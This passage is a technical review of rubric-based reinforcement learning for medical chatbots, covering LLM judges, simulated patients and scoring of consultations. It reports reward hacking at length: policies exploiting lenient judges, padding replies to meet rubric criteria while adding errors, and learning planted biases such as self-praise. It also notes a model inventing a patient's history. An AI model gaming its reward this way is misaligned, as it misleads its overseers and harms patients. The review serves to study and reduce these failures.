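Physicians can supply the labels instead. Zheng and colleagues did this for ClinConsensus, a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases with 30 yes-or-no criteria each. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 52,209 physician-labeled verdicts about replies from 12 models, then tested it on 82,500 verdicts about replies from 11 other models. Two separate groups of physicians had graded the test replies. The table gives each judge's macro-F1 against the physicians' grades.

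| Judge | First group | Second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained on physicians' verdicts | 0.844 | 0.808 | 0.826 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.782 | 0.771 | 0.777 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 | 0.759 |

The two groups of physicians agreed with each other at 0.772, so the trained judge agreed more closely with each group than the groups did with each other. The judge is also small enough for a trainer to run locally.

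GPT-5.1 scored lower partly because it graded more strictly than the physicians. It marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, while the physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. The small model scored slightly higher than GPT-5.1 even before training, and training raised its score by about 0.05.

The judge was tested on replies from models that did not write its training replies, but both sets of replies seem to come from the same 250 cases. If so, the judge had already learned how physicians apply those criteria. When training a policy, each question would bring new criteria, and the judge might agree with physicians less often on those. Zheng and colleagues have used the judge only to grade finished models. They kept GPT-5.1 as the main grader because it had not been trained on the benchmark's labels.

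### Updating the judge as the policy changes

A trained judge learns from replies that existed before the policy's training began. As the policy changes, it may start to write replies that the judge scores inaccurately. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), judges accepted a growing share of a small policy's answers during training, while the policy's accuracy on new problems stayed flat or fell.

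This didn't happen in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), which adjusted a reward once, on answers from four other models, and then froze it. Across the 25,600 answers the policy produced in each run, the average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy. Both experiments used problems with known answers, so neither shows how quickly a judge of medical dialogue would go out of date.

One remedy is to train the judge and the policy in turn. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) did this on general tasks with three models. One writes increasingly difficult tasks, the policy answers them, and the judge scores the answers. Each round trains all three. With a frozen judge, the policy did about as well as with a trained one for three rounds, then stopped improving. It finished 1.66 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.44 points lower on open-ended ones.

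A judge trained on its own scores would reinforce its own mistakes, so Chu and colleagues instead train it on pairs of answers, assuming that one is better because of how a model produced it. For example, they assume that an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks is better than one written in a single attempt. When Claude Opus 4.8 compared such pairs, it preferred the assembled answer only 21.1% of the time in the first round, though this later rose to 70–80%. The assumption would be riskier in medicine, because an answer written in several steps can still contain the wrong dose.

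Several related methods update the rubric instead of the judge. *EvoLM* (2026) and *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* alternate between training the policy and training the model that writes the criteria, and *EvoRubrics* (2026) updates both at every step. New criteria can catch faults that the old ones missed, but the first two methods keep the judge frozen, so it can keep misreading replies in the same way.

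Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, alternate between training the judge and training the rubric writer, and train the policy only afterwards. Training the judge first in each round gave an average score of 74.8 on tests of picking the better reply, compared with 72.4 for the reverse order. The rubric writer's reward depends on the judge's decisions, so it probably learns little while the judge is still poor.

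For medical dialogue, the main obstacle to regular updates is the cost of reliable labels. In the science experiment, GPT-4o labeled 500 replies for $2.43. Clinicians' evaluations in Rwanda cost $9.17 per answer, and at that rate 500 labels would cost about $4,600 for every update.

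## Scoring a whole consultation

The policy has only one short message to work from when it replies to the warfarin patient. In a consultation, it can ask for missing details before giving advice. Someone then has to answer its questions during training, and the reward has to cover the questions as well as the advice.

*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), a Google project, gives the example of Wendi, 33, who has swollen lips. She mentions "a blood pressure pill" but names it only if the doctor asks. It is lisinopril, which she started two weeks ago and which can cause this kind of swelling. A policy that never asks for the name could easily mistake the swelling for an allergy, however well it words its advice.

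Recorded consultations can't train this skill, because a transcript has no answer to a question the original doctor didn't ask. Trainers therefore have a language model play the patient.

### Simulating the patient

*Baichuan-M2* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the simulated patients that the Chinese company Baichuan built to train its medical model. Each combines a de-identified medical record with a personality and a social background, so a patient who is short of money may refuse an expensive test. The models playing these patients gave information nobody had asked for, contradicted their own records, and ended conversations too early or not at all. Larger models stayed in character better but cost too much to run during training. The team used a smaller model, with separate components to check its facts and decide when to end the conversation.

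When given the personality details, DeepSeek-V3 played the character better but disclosed more irrelevant private information and stuck less closely to the record.

For the next model, the company stopped using simulated patients who take the initiative. Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Baichuan-M3*, report that such patients disrupted the consultations and made them hard to reproduce. The new patients mostly answer questions. To make up for this, a quarter of the consultations start from a prewritten exchange that ends with the patient interrupting, often with an anxious question about how serious the problem is.

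In ResidencyRL, Gemini 3.5 Flash plays the patient from a written case that specifies personality, health literacy and any hidden facts. The patient answers only the first of several questions and keeps replies under about 50 words. In adversarial cases, the patient may play down an emergency, refuse to go to hospital or keep up a deception for several turns.

### Which turn earned the reward

When a whole consultation gets one reward, GRPO gives the question that uncovers Wendi's lisinopril the same credit as the question about whether she smokes. Training can still pick out the useful question, because consultations that include it will score higher on average, but this takes many consultations, and more as conversations get longer. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. Scoring parts of the consultation separately can reduce it.

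| What gets a reward | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each turn | Doctor-R1 | Feedback reaches the turn directly | The judge must guess what a question will lead to |
| The next reply in a fragment | *Baichuan-M2* | Criteria fit that moment | Later events don't affect the reward |
| Each stage | *Baichuan-M3* | Questions, tests and diagnosis have separate goals | A correct diagnosis doesn't directly reward the questions behind it |
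| The whole consultation | *ResidencyRL* | A question can earn credit for what it uncovers | All turns share one score |

Baichuan-M2 was trained on fragments of simulated consultations. For each fragment, a rubric generator writes weighted criteria for the next reply, and a judge scores the reply against them. The team chose fragments because long simulations tended to become repetitive or swap the roles of doctor and patient. The reward can be higher for a sensible next question, but it doesn't depend on whether the patient's answer changes the diagnosis.

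In a check on 100 cases, the generated criteria matched the experts' 92.7% of the time. However, GPT-4.1 did the matching and counted two criteria as a match if they belonged to the same dimension, so the figure is weak evidence that the generated criteria require the right facts.

Baichuan-M3 splits the consultation into four stages: questioning the patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests and making the final diagnosis. A consultation moves to the next stage only if its score passes a threshold. This avoids training the later stages on useless histories, but probably gives the policy little practice at recovering from a bad start.

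Questioning alone can take many turns, so the team also penalises individual turns:

advantage of a turn = (penalty factor × reward of the consultation − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The factor is 1 for a turn with no fault, about 0.9 for stiff wording and about 0.1 for a repeated question. The mean and standard deviation come from the rewards before penalties. Suppose four consultations score 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. In the consultation that scored 0.8, a faultless turn gets an advantage of +1.41, a stiffly worded one +0.85 and a repeated question −3.68. Training can then discourage the repetition without discouraging the rest of a good consultation. But because the factor never exceeds 1, a question that leads to the diagnosis gets no more credit than any other faultless turn.

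The Baichuan team compared this method with two simpler ones. A single reward for the whole consultation raised the rubric score but led to more redundant questions. Adding one overall penalty for repetition fixed that, but the questions no longer followed logically from one another. Penalising individual turns reduced repetition and kept the questions logically connected, according to GPT-5, which graded the consultations on both.

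The finished model scored 74.9 for questioning on ScanBench, the team's own set of 303 simulated cases with about 29 facts to find in each. That was 12.4 points above GPT-5.2 and more than 20 above experienced physicians. This doesn't show that the model consults better than physicians, because the score measures how much of a checklist is covered, and a physician may reasonably stop asking once the answer is clear.

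### How ResidencyRL scores a consultation

Liévin and colleagues trained Gemini 3.5 Flash with GRPO on about 57,000 generated cases. A consultation can run to 60 dialogue turns, plus eight tool calls for tasks such as submitting a diagnosis, a management plan and a plain-language summary for the patient. When the consultation ends, a judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores it on 26 sub-scales grouped into six dimensions. Nearly all the sub-scales run from 1 to 5.

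| Dimension | Sub-scales | Weight | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 6 | 3/9 | 1.00 |
| Diagnosis | 1 | 2/9 | 0.67 |
| Completeness of the history | 4 | 1/9 | 0.33 |
| Communication | 3 | 1/9 | 0.33 |
| Clinical documentation | 9 | 1/9 | 0.33 |
| Conversational style | 3 | 1/9 | 0.33 |

reward = 3 × weighted average of the six dimensions − penalties

The first part runs from 0 to 3 and the penalties have a cap of 3, so the reward runs from −3 to 3.

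Communication counts half as much as diagnosis and a third as much as management. Its sub-scales, adapted from the best-practices instrument used to test AMIE, cover building a relationship, gathering information and responding to emotions. One more point for responding to emotions adds about 0.03 to the reward, compared with 0.17 for one more point for diagnosis.

Eight safety flags carry larger penalties. Four apply to every case:

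- **Invented clinical information:** 2 points.
- **A contraindicated treatment or action:** 3 points.
- **Revealing the clinician's management plan to the patient:** 2 points.
- **Any other safety problem:** 1 point.

The other four penalties apply only to adversarial cases. Missing a critical question lowers the score by 2 points. Missing a warning sign, underestimating the urgency or doing something the case rules out lowers it by 3.

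Three system-level penalties also apply, for malformed tool calls, failing to end the consultation properly and excessive length. The length penalty starts at 0.1 after 30 turns and reaches 1.0 at 40. Without it, the policy went through long lists of symptoms instead of testing a likely explanation.

Unlike Doctor-R1's veto, these penalties preserve differences between unsafe consultations, so GRPO can still learn from a group in which every consultation misses a warning sign. But a consultation with a 2-point flag can outscore a safe one. For example, a consultation that earns 2.7 points but misses a critical question gets a reward of 0.7, more than a safe but poor consultation that earns 0.6. Because of the cap, further violations don't lower the reward once a 3-point flag applies.

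Liévin and colleagues split the judge's work into eight calls, one for each group of criteria. Each call includes the reference case but only the relevant parts of the consultation and paperwork. This should keep a kind tone from raising the score for a drug dose, which could happen with Doctor-R1's single call, but they don't report testing this by rewriting the tone of a consultation. The three communication scores share a call, so they could still influence one another.

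### Results from the judge and from clinicians

The first test used 200 ordinary and 200 adversarial cases that were not in the training set. The scoring system that had supplied the reward also graded the results.

| Measure | Ordinary, before | Ordinary, after | Adversarial, before | Adversarial, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis rated 4 or 5 out of 5 | 86.4% | 88.4% | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| Overall management, out of 5 | 3.98 | 4.52 | 3.94 | 4.51 |
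| Responding to emotions, out of 5 | 2.63 | 3.06 | 2.74 | 3.57 |
| Missed a critical question | – | – | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Missed a warning sign | – | – | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Underestimated the urgency | – | – | 4.0% | 4.5% |

Training cut missed warning signs by 31% in relative terms, but the agent still missed a warning sign in nearly a third of the adversarial cases. Diagnosis barely changed in ordinary cases. The score for responding to emotions rose to 3.06. The rubric describes a 3 for communication as "professional but formulaic", with generic empathy.

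Training improved the model's communication score more than showing it good examples did. On a scale of 0 to 1, the untrained model scored 0.51, which rose to 0.54 when its prompt included five of the best training consultations. After training, the model scored 0.61.

Because the training judge graded these results, Liévin and colleagues treat them mainly as evidence that the policy learned to raise its reward. They put more weight on tests with other cases and graders. In one, board-certified physicians compared pairs of consultations without knowing which model produced them. Clinicians designed the cases, but a language model still played the patient. Both models ran inside the same clinical software, which its developers had tuned for the untrained model. Of the 100 sampled cases, 97 were usable.

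| Physicians' comparison | Preferred trained | Tie | Preferred untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impression | 87.6% | 2.1% | 10.3% |
| Safety of the management plan | 42.3% | 54.6% | 3.1% |
| Empathy and tone | 29.9% | 62% | 8.2% |

The trained agent's biggest advantage was thoroughness. The physicians preferred its information gathering in 90.7% of cases but mostly saw no difference in empathy.

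One case shows why more questions are not always better. A man reported that he had twice been unable to speak properly that morning, which suggested a transient ischaemic attack, a warning sign of stroke. The untrained model sent him for emergency assessment almost at once, but then invented a medical history for the clinical notes. The trained agent asked about medical conditions, medicines and family history before sending him to the emergency department. The reviewing physician preferred the fuller history but questioned whether a patient in this situation should have to wait for it.

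Liévin and colleagues also used the 97 cases to check a related automatic grader, which scored each consultation against criteria written for that case. They compared the trained agent's lead in these scores with the physicians' preferences. The median lead was 0.61 points in the 85 cases where physicians preferred the trained agent and 0.31 in the other 12. The scores therefore partly matched the physicians' preferences, but still tended to favor the trained agent when the physicians didn't. The researchers say this is likely because the agent had trained against similar scoring. The comparison doesn't directly check the training judge or test the communication scores separately.

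### What a simulated patient can show about experience

A simulated patient can present the same undisclosed drug or the same frightened remark to several models, and a developer can simulate emergencies without endangering anyone. Simulation is a reasonable way to test whether a policy notices and responds to a concern, but it can't show whether a real person would feel heard, trust the advice or follow it. In ResidencyRL, the judge scores the communication from the transcript and the simulated patient gives no rating, so the reward measures how the conversation looks to a third party.

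Physicians found 99 of 100 ResidencyRL consultations realistic, but believable patients can still be a poor sample of real ones, who vary more in what they mention and how they react. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues studied how 1,298 people in the UK used language models for medical decisions. Each participant read a medical scenario and decided what might be wrong and what to do. Given the full scenario, three language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%.

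Some of this loss came from how people described the problem. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out important information. Participants also didn't always adopt a correct suggestion. When Bean and colleagues replaced the people with simulated users, the models did better. The simulated results varied differently from those of real people and correlated only weakly with them. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, so newer ones may lose less, but the experiment shows how much a simulation can overestimate a system's usefulness.

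Simulated patients also talk differently from people. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, gave ten models the doctor's side of 21 consultations and compared their answers with those of human actors. All ten stayed closer to the doctor's last question than the actors did and used fewer interjections, such as hesitations, and most gave longer answers. A policy trained with such patients encounters fewer answers that go off the subject or address a different question. Real patients may differ from the models even more, since the actors were also playing a part.

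Simulated patients are particularly weak on emotion. *EmoPatient* (2026), which presents a simulator for practicing palliative care conversations, observes that earlier systems treat changes in emotion as a side issue. *It Talks Like a Patient, But Feels Different* (2026) cites several evaluations in which medical learners found AI patients fluent but felt a lack of human connection. Baichuan-M3's passive patients may make this worse, because patients who interrupt and keep raising their worries test a doctor's manner most.

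In another ResidencyRL case, a woman demanded abdominal surgery that she didn't appear to need. The trained agent asked twice whether she could be pregnant, although she objected. A reviewing physician praised this persistence, and pregnancy does affect which scans and treatments are safe. But a real patient might have closed the chat, and the reward has no term for patients leaving.

### Shared blind spots

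ResidencyRL uses Gemini models for every role in training. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes and checks the cases and judges the consultations, while Gemini 3.5 Flash plays the patient and is the starting point for the policy. So if the policy and the judge make the same error about a treatment, the reference case could contain it too, and then nothing would contradict it. The cases take their symptoms from DDXPlus, an outside diagnosis dataset, which gives some protection against invented findings but not against wrong treatment.

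The risk is probably greater for empathy, which has no correct answer to check against. The policy may learn phrases that a Gemini judge scores as caring but a person finds formulaic. The results are consistent with this. The training judge's scores for responding to emotions clearly improved, but physicians saw no difference in empathy and tone in 62% of their comparisons. However, the two tests used different cases and software, so the judge may not be the reason their results differ.

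Using another language model to check the simulated patients may not solve the problem. *PSI-Bench* (2026), which compares simulated patients with depression to real people, cites earlier work in which model judges' realism ratings ran opposite to experts'.

Liévin and colleagues acknowledge the risk of shared blind spots and call for outside clinical evidence. Some comes from the physicians' comparison and from tests on AgentClinic, a benchmark with a different patient simulator. Diagnostic accuracy there rose from 81.4% to 85.6% on exam-style cases and from 53.5% to 60.0% on cases from hospital records, though neither gain was statistically significant. These tests make it less likely that the agent learned only to score well with its own judge. But AgentClinic measured only diagnosis, and the physicians were reading conversations with simulated patients. Liévin and colleagues have not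 yet tested the trained agent with real patients.

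## How trained models exploit the rubric and the judge

A policy can raise its reward in two ways without giving patients better replies. The judge may credit a reply for a criterion it doesn't meet. Or the judge may score every criterion correctly, but the rubric leaves out something that matters.

Both can happen with the warfarin question. Suppose Reply B, which originally gave only the right dose, now ends with "Warfarin clinics check people's blood regularly." The judge might wrongly pass it on the criterion about informing the clinic, although the reply never tells the patient to do that. The 3 extra points raise B's reward from 0.5 to 0.8 and its advantage from 0 to +0.60. Reply C does tell the patient to inform the clinic and is judged correctly on every criterion, but its advantage drops from 0 to −0.20 because the group's average reward has gone up.

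Now suppose Reply A, which meets every positive criterion, also tells the patient to avoid green vegetables all week to make up for the missed tablet. This is bad advice because a sudden change of diet can alter warfarin's effect, but the reward stays at 1.0 because the rubric has no criterion about food. A better judge would fix the first fault but not this gap in the rubric.

### One training judge and three reference judges

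Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiment to tell these faults apart. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub. In each domain, they trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B, and kept all other settings the same.

A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policies during training but never supplied the reward. The panel applied the same rubrics to the same replies, so any gap between its score and the training reward comes from the training judge. To look for exploitation of the rubric itself, the panel also compared replies from the trained and untrained policies without seeing the rubric.

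On medical replies from the untrained policy, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of verdicts and GPT-4o-mini on 82.9%. GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed a criterion in 10.3% of verdicts and wrongly failed one in 6.8%. The wrong passes matter more here because a policy can learn to write replies that get them.

The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues checked it against medical experts on about 3,200 verdicts, and its members scored a macro-F1 of about 0.80. The replies in that check came from older GPT-4 models, so it doesn't show how well the panel grades a policy that has learned to get high scores from a judge.

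### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts. The exploitation rate covers only the criteria that the training judge credits now but didn't credit at the previous check:

exploitation rate = points for newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject ÷ points for all newly credited criteria

Suppose the judge starts to credit the policy for telling the patient to inform the clinic (3 points) and for explaining the bleeding risk (2 points). If all three panel members reject the first and at least one accepts the second, the rate is 3/5, or 60%. A criterion that only two members reject doesn't count as rejected, which makes the measure conservative.

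| Training judge | Medical prompts | Science prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel judged that about two thirds of the newly credited points were for things the replies didn't contain. With larger policies, the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5, this share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

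Random errors by the judge could raise the rate a little without any exploitation. They keep producing false new credits, which make up a larger share of all new credits once the policy has few real improvements left to make. But random errors can't explain the whole rise, because the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off.

HealthBench scores show the same split. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9% and stayed close to that score. Training with the weak judge was still better than no training on this measure, which the exploitation rate alone doesn't show.

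### What judges wrongly accept

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs, had GPT-5.4 explain each one, and sorted the explanations into three types. The examples below are invented.

| Error | Share | Criterion | What the reply contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Tells a patient with a rash from penicillin to stop the drug and call the prescriber | "Stop taking the penicillin." |
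| Treats implied content as stated | 34.6% | Asks whether the patient is pregnant | "Some of these medicines are unsuitable in pregnancy." |
| Accepts a related topic as the required claim | 29.4% | Warns that ibuprofen can worsen the patient's kidney disease | "Ibuprofen can upset your stomach, so take it with food." |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The most common error, at 32.9%, was accepting a response that met only half of a two-part requirement. The judge's instructions already required every part to be met, so repeating this more firmly may not help much. Splitting compound criteria, as good rubric writers already do, would prevent this error.

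*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested the second type more directly. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether this differs by region. The rubric requires the policy to ask where the patient lives. The reply only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still marks the criterion as met.

They took 1,000 replies that a judge had credited during training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever met the criterion. As a control, GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements from another copy of each reply. The table shows how often the judge still gave credit after each kind of deletion.

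| Judge | After deleting the required content | After deleting generic statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, removing the content a criterion asks for lowered the score by only 11 points more than removing filler did. Some of the remaining credit may be deserved if GPT-5.5 missed part of that content when editing. Even so, this judge gives a policy little incentive to ask the patient anything, because discussing the topic without asking the question usually earns the same points.

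### When the judge is right and the reply is worse

The second fault is clearest in the medical run with the stronger judge, where wrong credits were less common. On 500 prompts, the three panel models preferred the trained policy's reply in 85.8% of cases when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's reply in 78.4% of cases without it.

The panel also scored the replies from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

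| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The replies had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. On the panel's scale, a 5 for correctness means one or two wrong claims and a 3 means three or four, so the fall in the correctness score amounts to roughly one more wrong claim per reply. As the replies met more of the content criteria, they made more claims and more wrong ones, but the share of claims that were wrong doesn't seem to have risen.

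The panel worked without the rubric, but its own instructions made the comparison less neutral. It was told to score conciseness, count false claims, and rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate reply. These are reasonable criteria for medical advice, but they match almost exactly what training had made worse. Different instructions might have produced a smaller majority for the untrained policy. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar result with other policies and judges. Two models without a rubric preferred the untrained policy's medical replies in 66% and 94% of pairs. Neither comparison used physicians as judges.

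Mahmoud and colleagues trace the problem to what the rubrics reward. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. A rubric's author can list the facts that a reply about warfarin should contain, but not every false or useless thing it might add.

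The policy improved mainly on the criteria that carried the most points. After training, it met 42.5% of the weighted presence criteria, up from 27.6%, while the figure for absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Disclaimer criteria showed the largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Criteria for specific factual statements carried about half of the total weight, but the share met rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%, presumably because advising a patient to consult a doctor is easier to learn than pharmacology.

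HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on presence and 22.5% on absence. When Mahmoud and colleagues tested the same policy on HealthBench conversations, the panel's overall score without the rubric fell by only 0.24 points, which they see as consistent with the better balance. But the balance of HealthBench's rubrics can't explain the smaller fall, because the policy had trained on RubricHub's rubrics in both cases and the panel scored without seeing HealthBench's. The difference in conversations is a more likely reason. A proper test would train one policy on balanced rubrics and another on unbalanced ones.

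The presence imbalance may not be the only cause, since *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reduced the harm by changing how the verdicts are combined, without changing the criteria.

### Which remedies have medical evidence

Each of the six remedies below has been tested on medical data at least once, but none of the tests had clinicians compare replies from policies trained with and without the remedy.

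| Remedy | Medical data | Standard used to grade it |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger training judge | RubricHub questions, HealthBench | The three-model panel; GPT-4.1 on HealthBench |
| Early-stopping signal | RubricHub questions | The three-model panel |
| Dropping criteria at random | HealthBench-Hard | One stronger model |
| Checking for required content | HealthBench-Hard, PubMedQA | One model; human experts' labels on PubMedQA |
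| Detecting hacking from outputs | HealthBench, with planted biases | Onset dates that the researchers calculated and audited |
| Adjusting scores for length | HealthBench-Hard, HealthBench Professional | One model |

### A stronger judge, or an earlier stop

Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B had the largest effect on wrong credits. It also reduced the policy's loss of overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95, as measured by GPT-5.4 comparing medical replies without the rubric.

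A developer might not have predicted such a difference from an ordinary accuracy check. Against the medical experts, GPT-OSS-120B had a macro-F1 of 0.80 and GPT-4o-mini 0.76. Over hundreds of steps, training can push a policy toward the cases that the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini gets wrong, so a 4-point gap that seems acceptable given the savings can become a larger problem. Severity also matters, since a policy can exploit a lenient judge more than a strict one that has the same agreement with the experts.

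For trainers who can't afford a panel, Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no judge:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's own prompt and sample ten replies to each of 300 questions.
2. Calculate how probable the policy finds those replies with the rubric in the prompt, and how probable without it.
3. Subtract the first average log-probability per token from the second.

The signal is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. The trainer stops when the signal peaks. Within each run, the signal correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of it. GPT-4o-mini's reward kept rising almost to the end of the run, so it did not show when the panel's score had peaked.

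The signal helps choose when to stop training, but it can't make up for a weak judge. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, across three sizes of policy, stopping where the training reward peaked lost 0.45 to 1.81 points of panel score, compared with at most 0.13 for stopping at the signal. The best checkpoint under the weak judge was still 2.6 points behind the strong judge's best on HealthBench. The signal also can't reveal the second fault, because it measures how far the policy has absorbed the rubric, including the rubric's omissions. Under the strong judge, the signal kept improving to the end of training, even though the panel liked that policy's replies less when it judged them without the rubric.

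In the same experiment, the untrained policy scored 0.75 with the panel when its prompt included the criteria. After training with the weak judge, the policy never scored above 0.38 without them. Although a deployed model has no rubric, these scores suggest that the policy could often write the required content but failed to identify what to include.

### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make the rubric harder to memorize. At each training step, they randomly leave 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria out of the reward, but always keep at least three. They drop the same criteria for all replies to a prompt so that GRPO compares scores based on the same criteria. A trick that satisfies only "is well organized" then raises the reward only when that criterion is kept.

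One study trained Qwen3 policies on RubricHub's medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded the policies on HealthBench-Hard. Without dropout, the 8B policy's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%.

| HealthBench-Hard, 8B policy | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
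|---|---|---|---|
| Best score from Claude | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| Average score from Claude, steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Criteria credited by GPT-4o-mini but not by Claude | 40.4% | 38.9% | 37.2% |

Dropout slows the decline in score but hardly changes the peak. Stopping the run without dropout at step 240 would have given a higher score than the late average with dropout, so the method mainly helps when the trainer doesn't know when to stop. Even with dropout, more than a third of all criteria still got undeserved credit. Among smaller policies, dropping half the criteria added 3.0 points at 4B but nothing at 1.7B, where dropping 30% added 1.7 points.

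Duplicate criteria weaken the effect of randomly leaving criteria out. If two criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also group criteria with similar wording and drop each group together. This improved Claude's score further at every model size. An existing method does the reverse, giving more weight to the criteria on which replies differ most. It scored 27.0, lower than no intervention.

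Random dropping is as likely to remove a vital criterion as a trivial one. On the fever question, the higher drop rate would remove the referral criterion from the reward in about half the steps, and in those steps a reply that advised keeping the baby at home would lose no reward for that advice. The average scores don't suggest that dropping did harm, and context awareness even improved. But an average over HealthBench-Hard is a poor measure of whether emergency referrals got worse, and a cautious trainer could exempt the critical criteria from dropping.

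Dropout doesn't add anything to the rubric either, so a fault that no criterion covers stays uncovered.

### Checking that the required content is there

MetaRubric asks the judge for three scores on each criterion instead of one. The first is whether the reply satisfies it, the second whether the required information or action is present, and the third whether the available evidence supports it. The criterion then earns the lowest of the three:

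credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

In the stent case, a judge might give 0.9 for satisfaction because the reply mentions regions. If it gives 0 for coverage because the reply asks no question, the credit is 0. The same model still gives all three scores, so this approach depends on the model answering narrower questions more accurately.

Fan and Yoon add a check that doesn't depend on the judge. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, answers multiple-choice questions about the case using only the policy's reply. They keep only questions that the small model can't answer without the reply, so a correct answer suggests that the reply contained the relevant fact. Another part of the reward falls when a reply is padded or off topic. Between stages of training, the method also rewords ambiguous criteria and gives more weight to the types of criteria the policy keeps failing.

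The table gives scores on HealthBench-Hard's accuracy axis, with GPT-5.5 as the grader. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that computes the size of each update differently.

| Policy | Before training | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.83 | 10.56 | 13.28 | 13.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.24 | 7.15 | 9.72 | 10.34 |
| Gemma-e2b | 11.23 | 13.07 | 14.94 | 15.68 |

MetaRubric beats ordinary GRPO by 2.5 to 3.2 points, but changing the optimiser achieves most of that gain without any new checks. The presence and support checks account for a small part of it. Removing them lowered the 4B policy's score by 1.22 points. Keeping them but freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered it by 3.17 points, which would leave the policy at about 9.9, below ordinary GRPO. Rewording and reweighting the rubric therefore seem to contribute more than the checks, but each setting had only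 one training run, so none of these differences is reliable.

The PubMedQA results are more reliable because human experts labeled the correct answers (yes, no or maybe) to questions about research abstracts. The 4B policy reached 78.4% with MetaRubric, 76.6% with Dr. GRPO and 72.4% with GRPO. This is the closest any of the remedies came to being tested against human judgement, but reading an abstract correctly is very different from answering a patient.

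### Detecting hacking from the training outputs

A trainer could also watch for hacking and step in. To test a detector, researchers need runs in which they know when the hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, create such runs with a system called CHERRL, which plants a known bias in the judge:

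reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 if the reply shows the planted feature

The feature may be certain words, a phrase wishing the user well, praise of the reply itself, or a fixed format. Because CHERRL records the two parts separately, researchers can identify when the policy starts optimizing for the bonus.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench with one planted bias at a time. The model began exploiting good wishes at step 68, favored words at step 91 and self-praise at step 460. It never learned to exploit the format bias. Early in training, good wishes and favored words were about as common in good replies as in poor ones. Self-praise was less common in good replies, so learning to reply well probably delayed its discovery. This pattern is a concern for medical dialogue because a warm phrase fits easily into good advice.

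The damage also varied by bias. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. After training with the self-praise bias, it scored 36.1, lower than before training, compared with 43.2 for good wishes and 44.4 for favored words.

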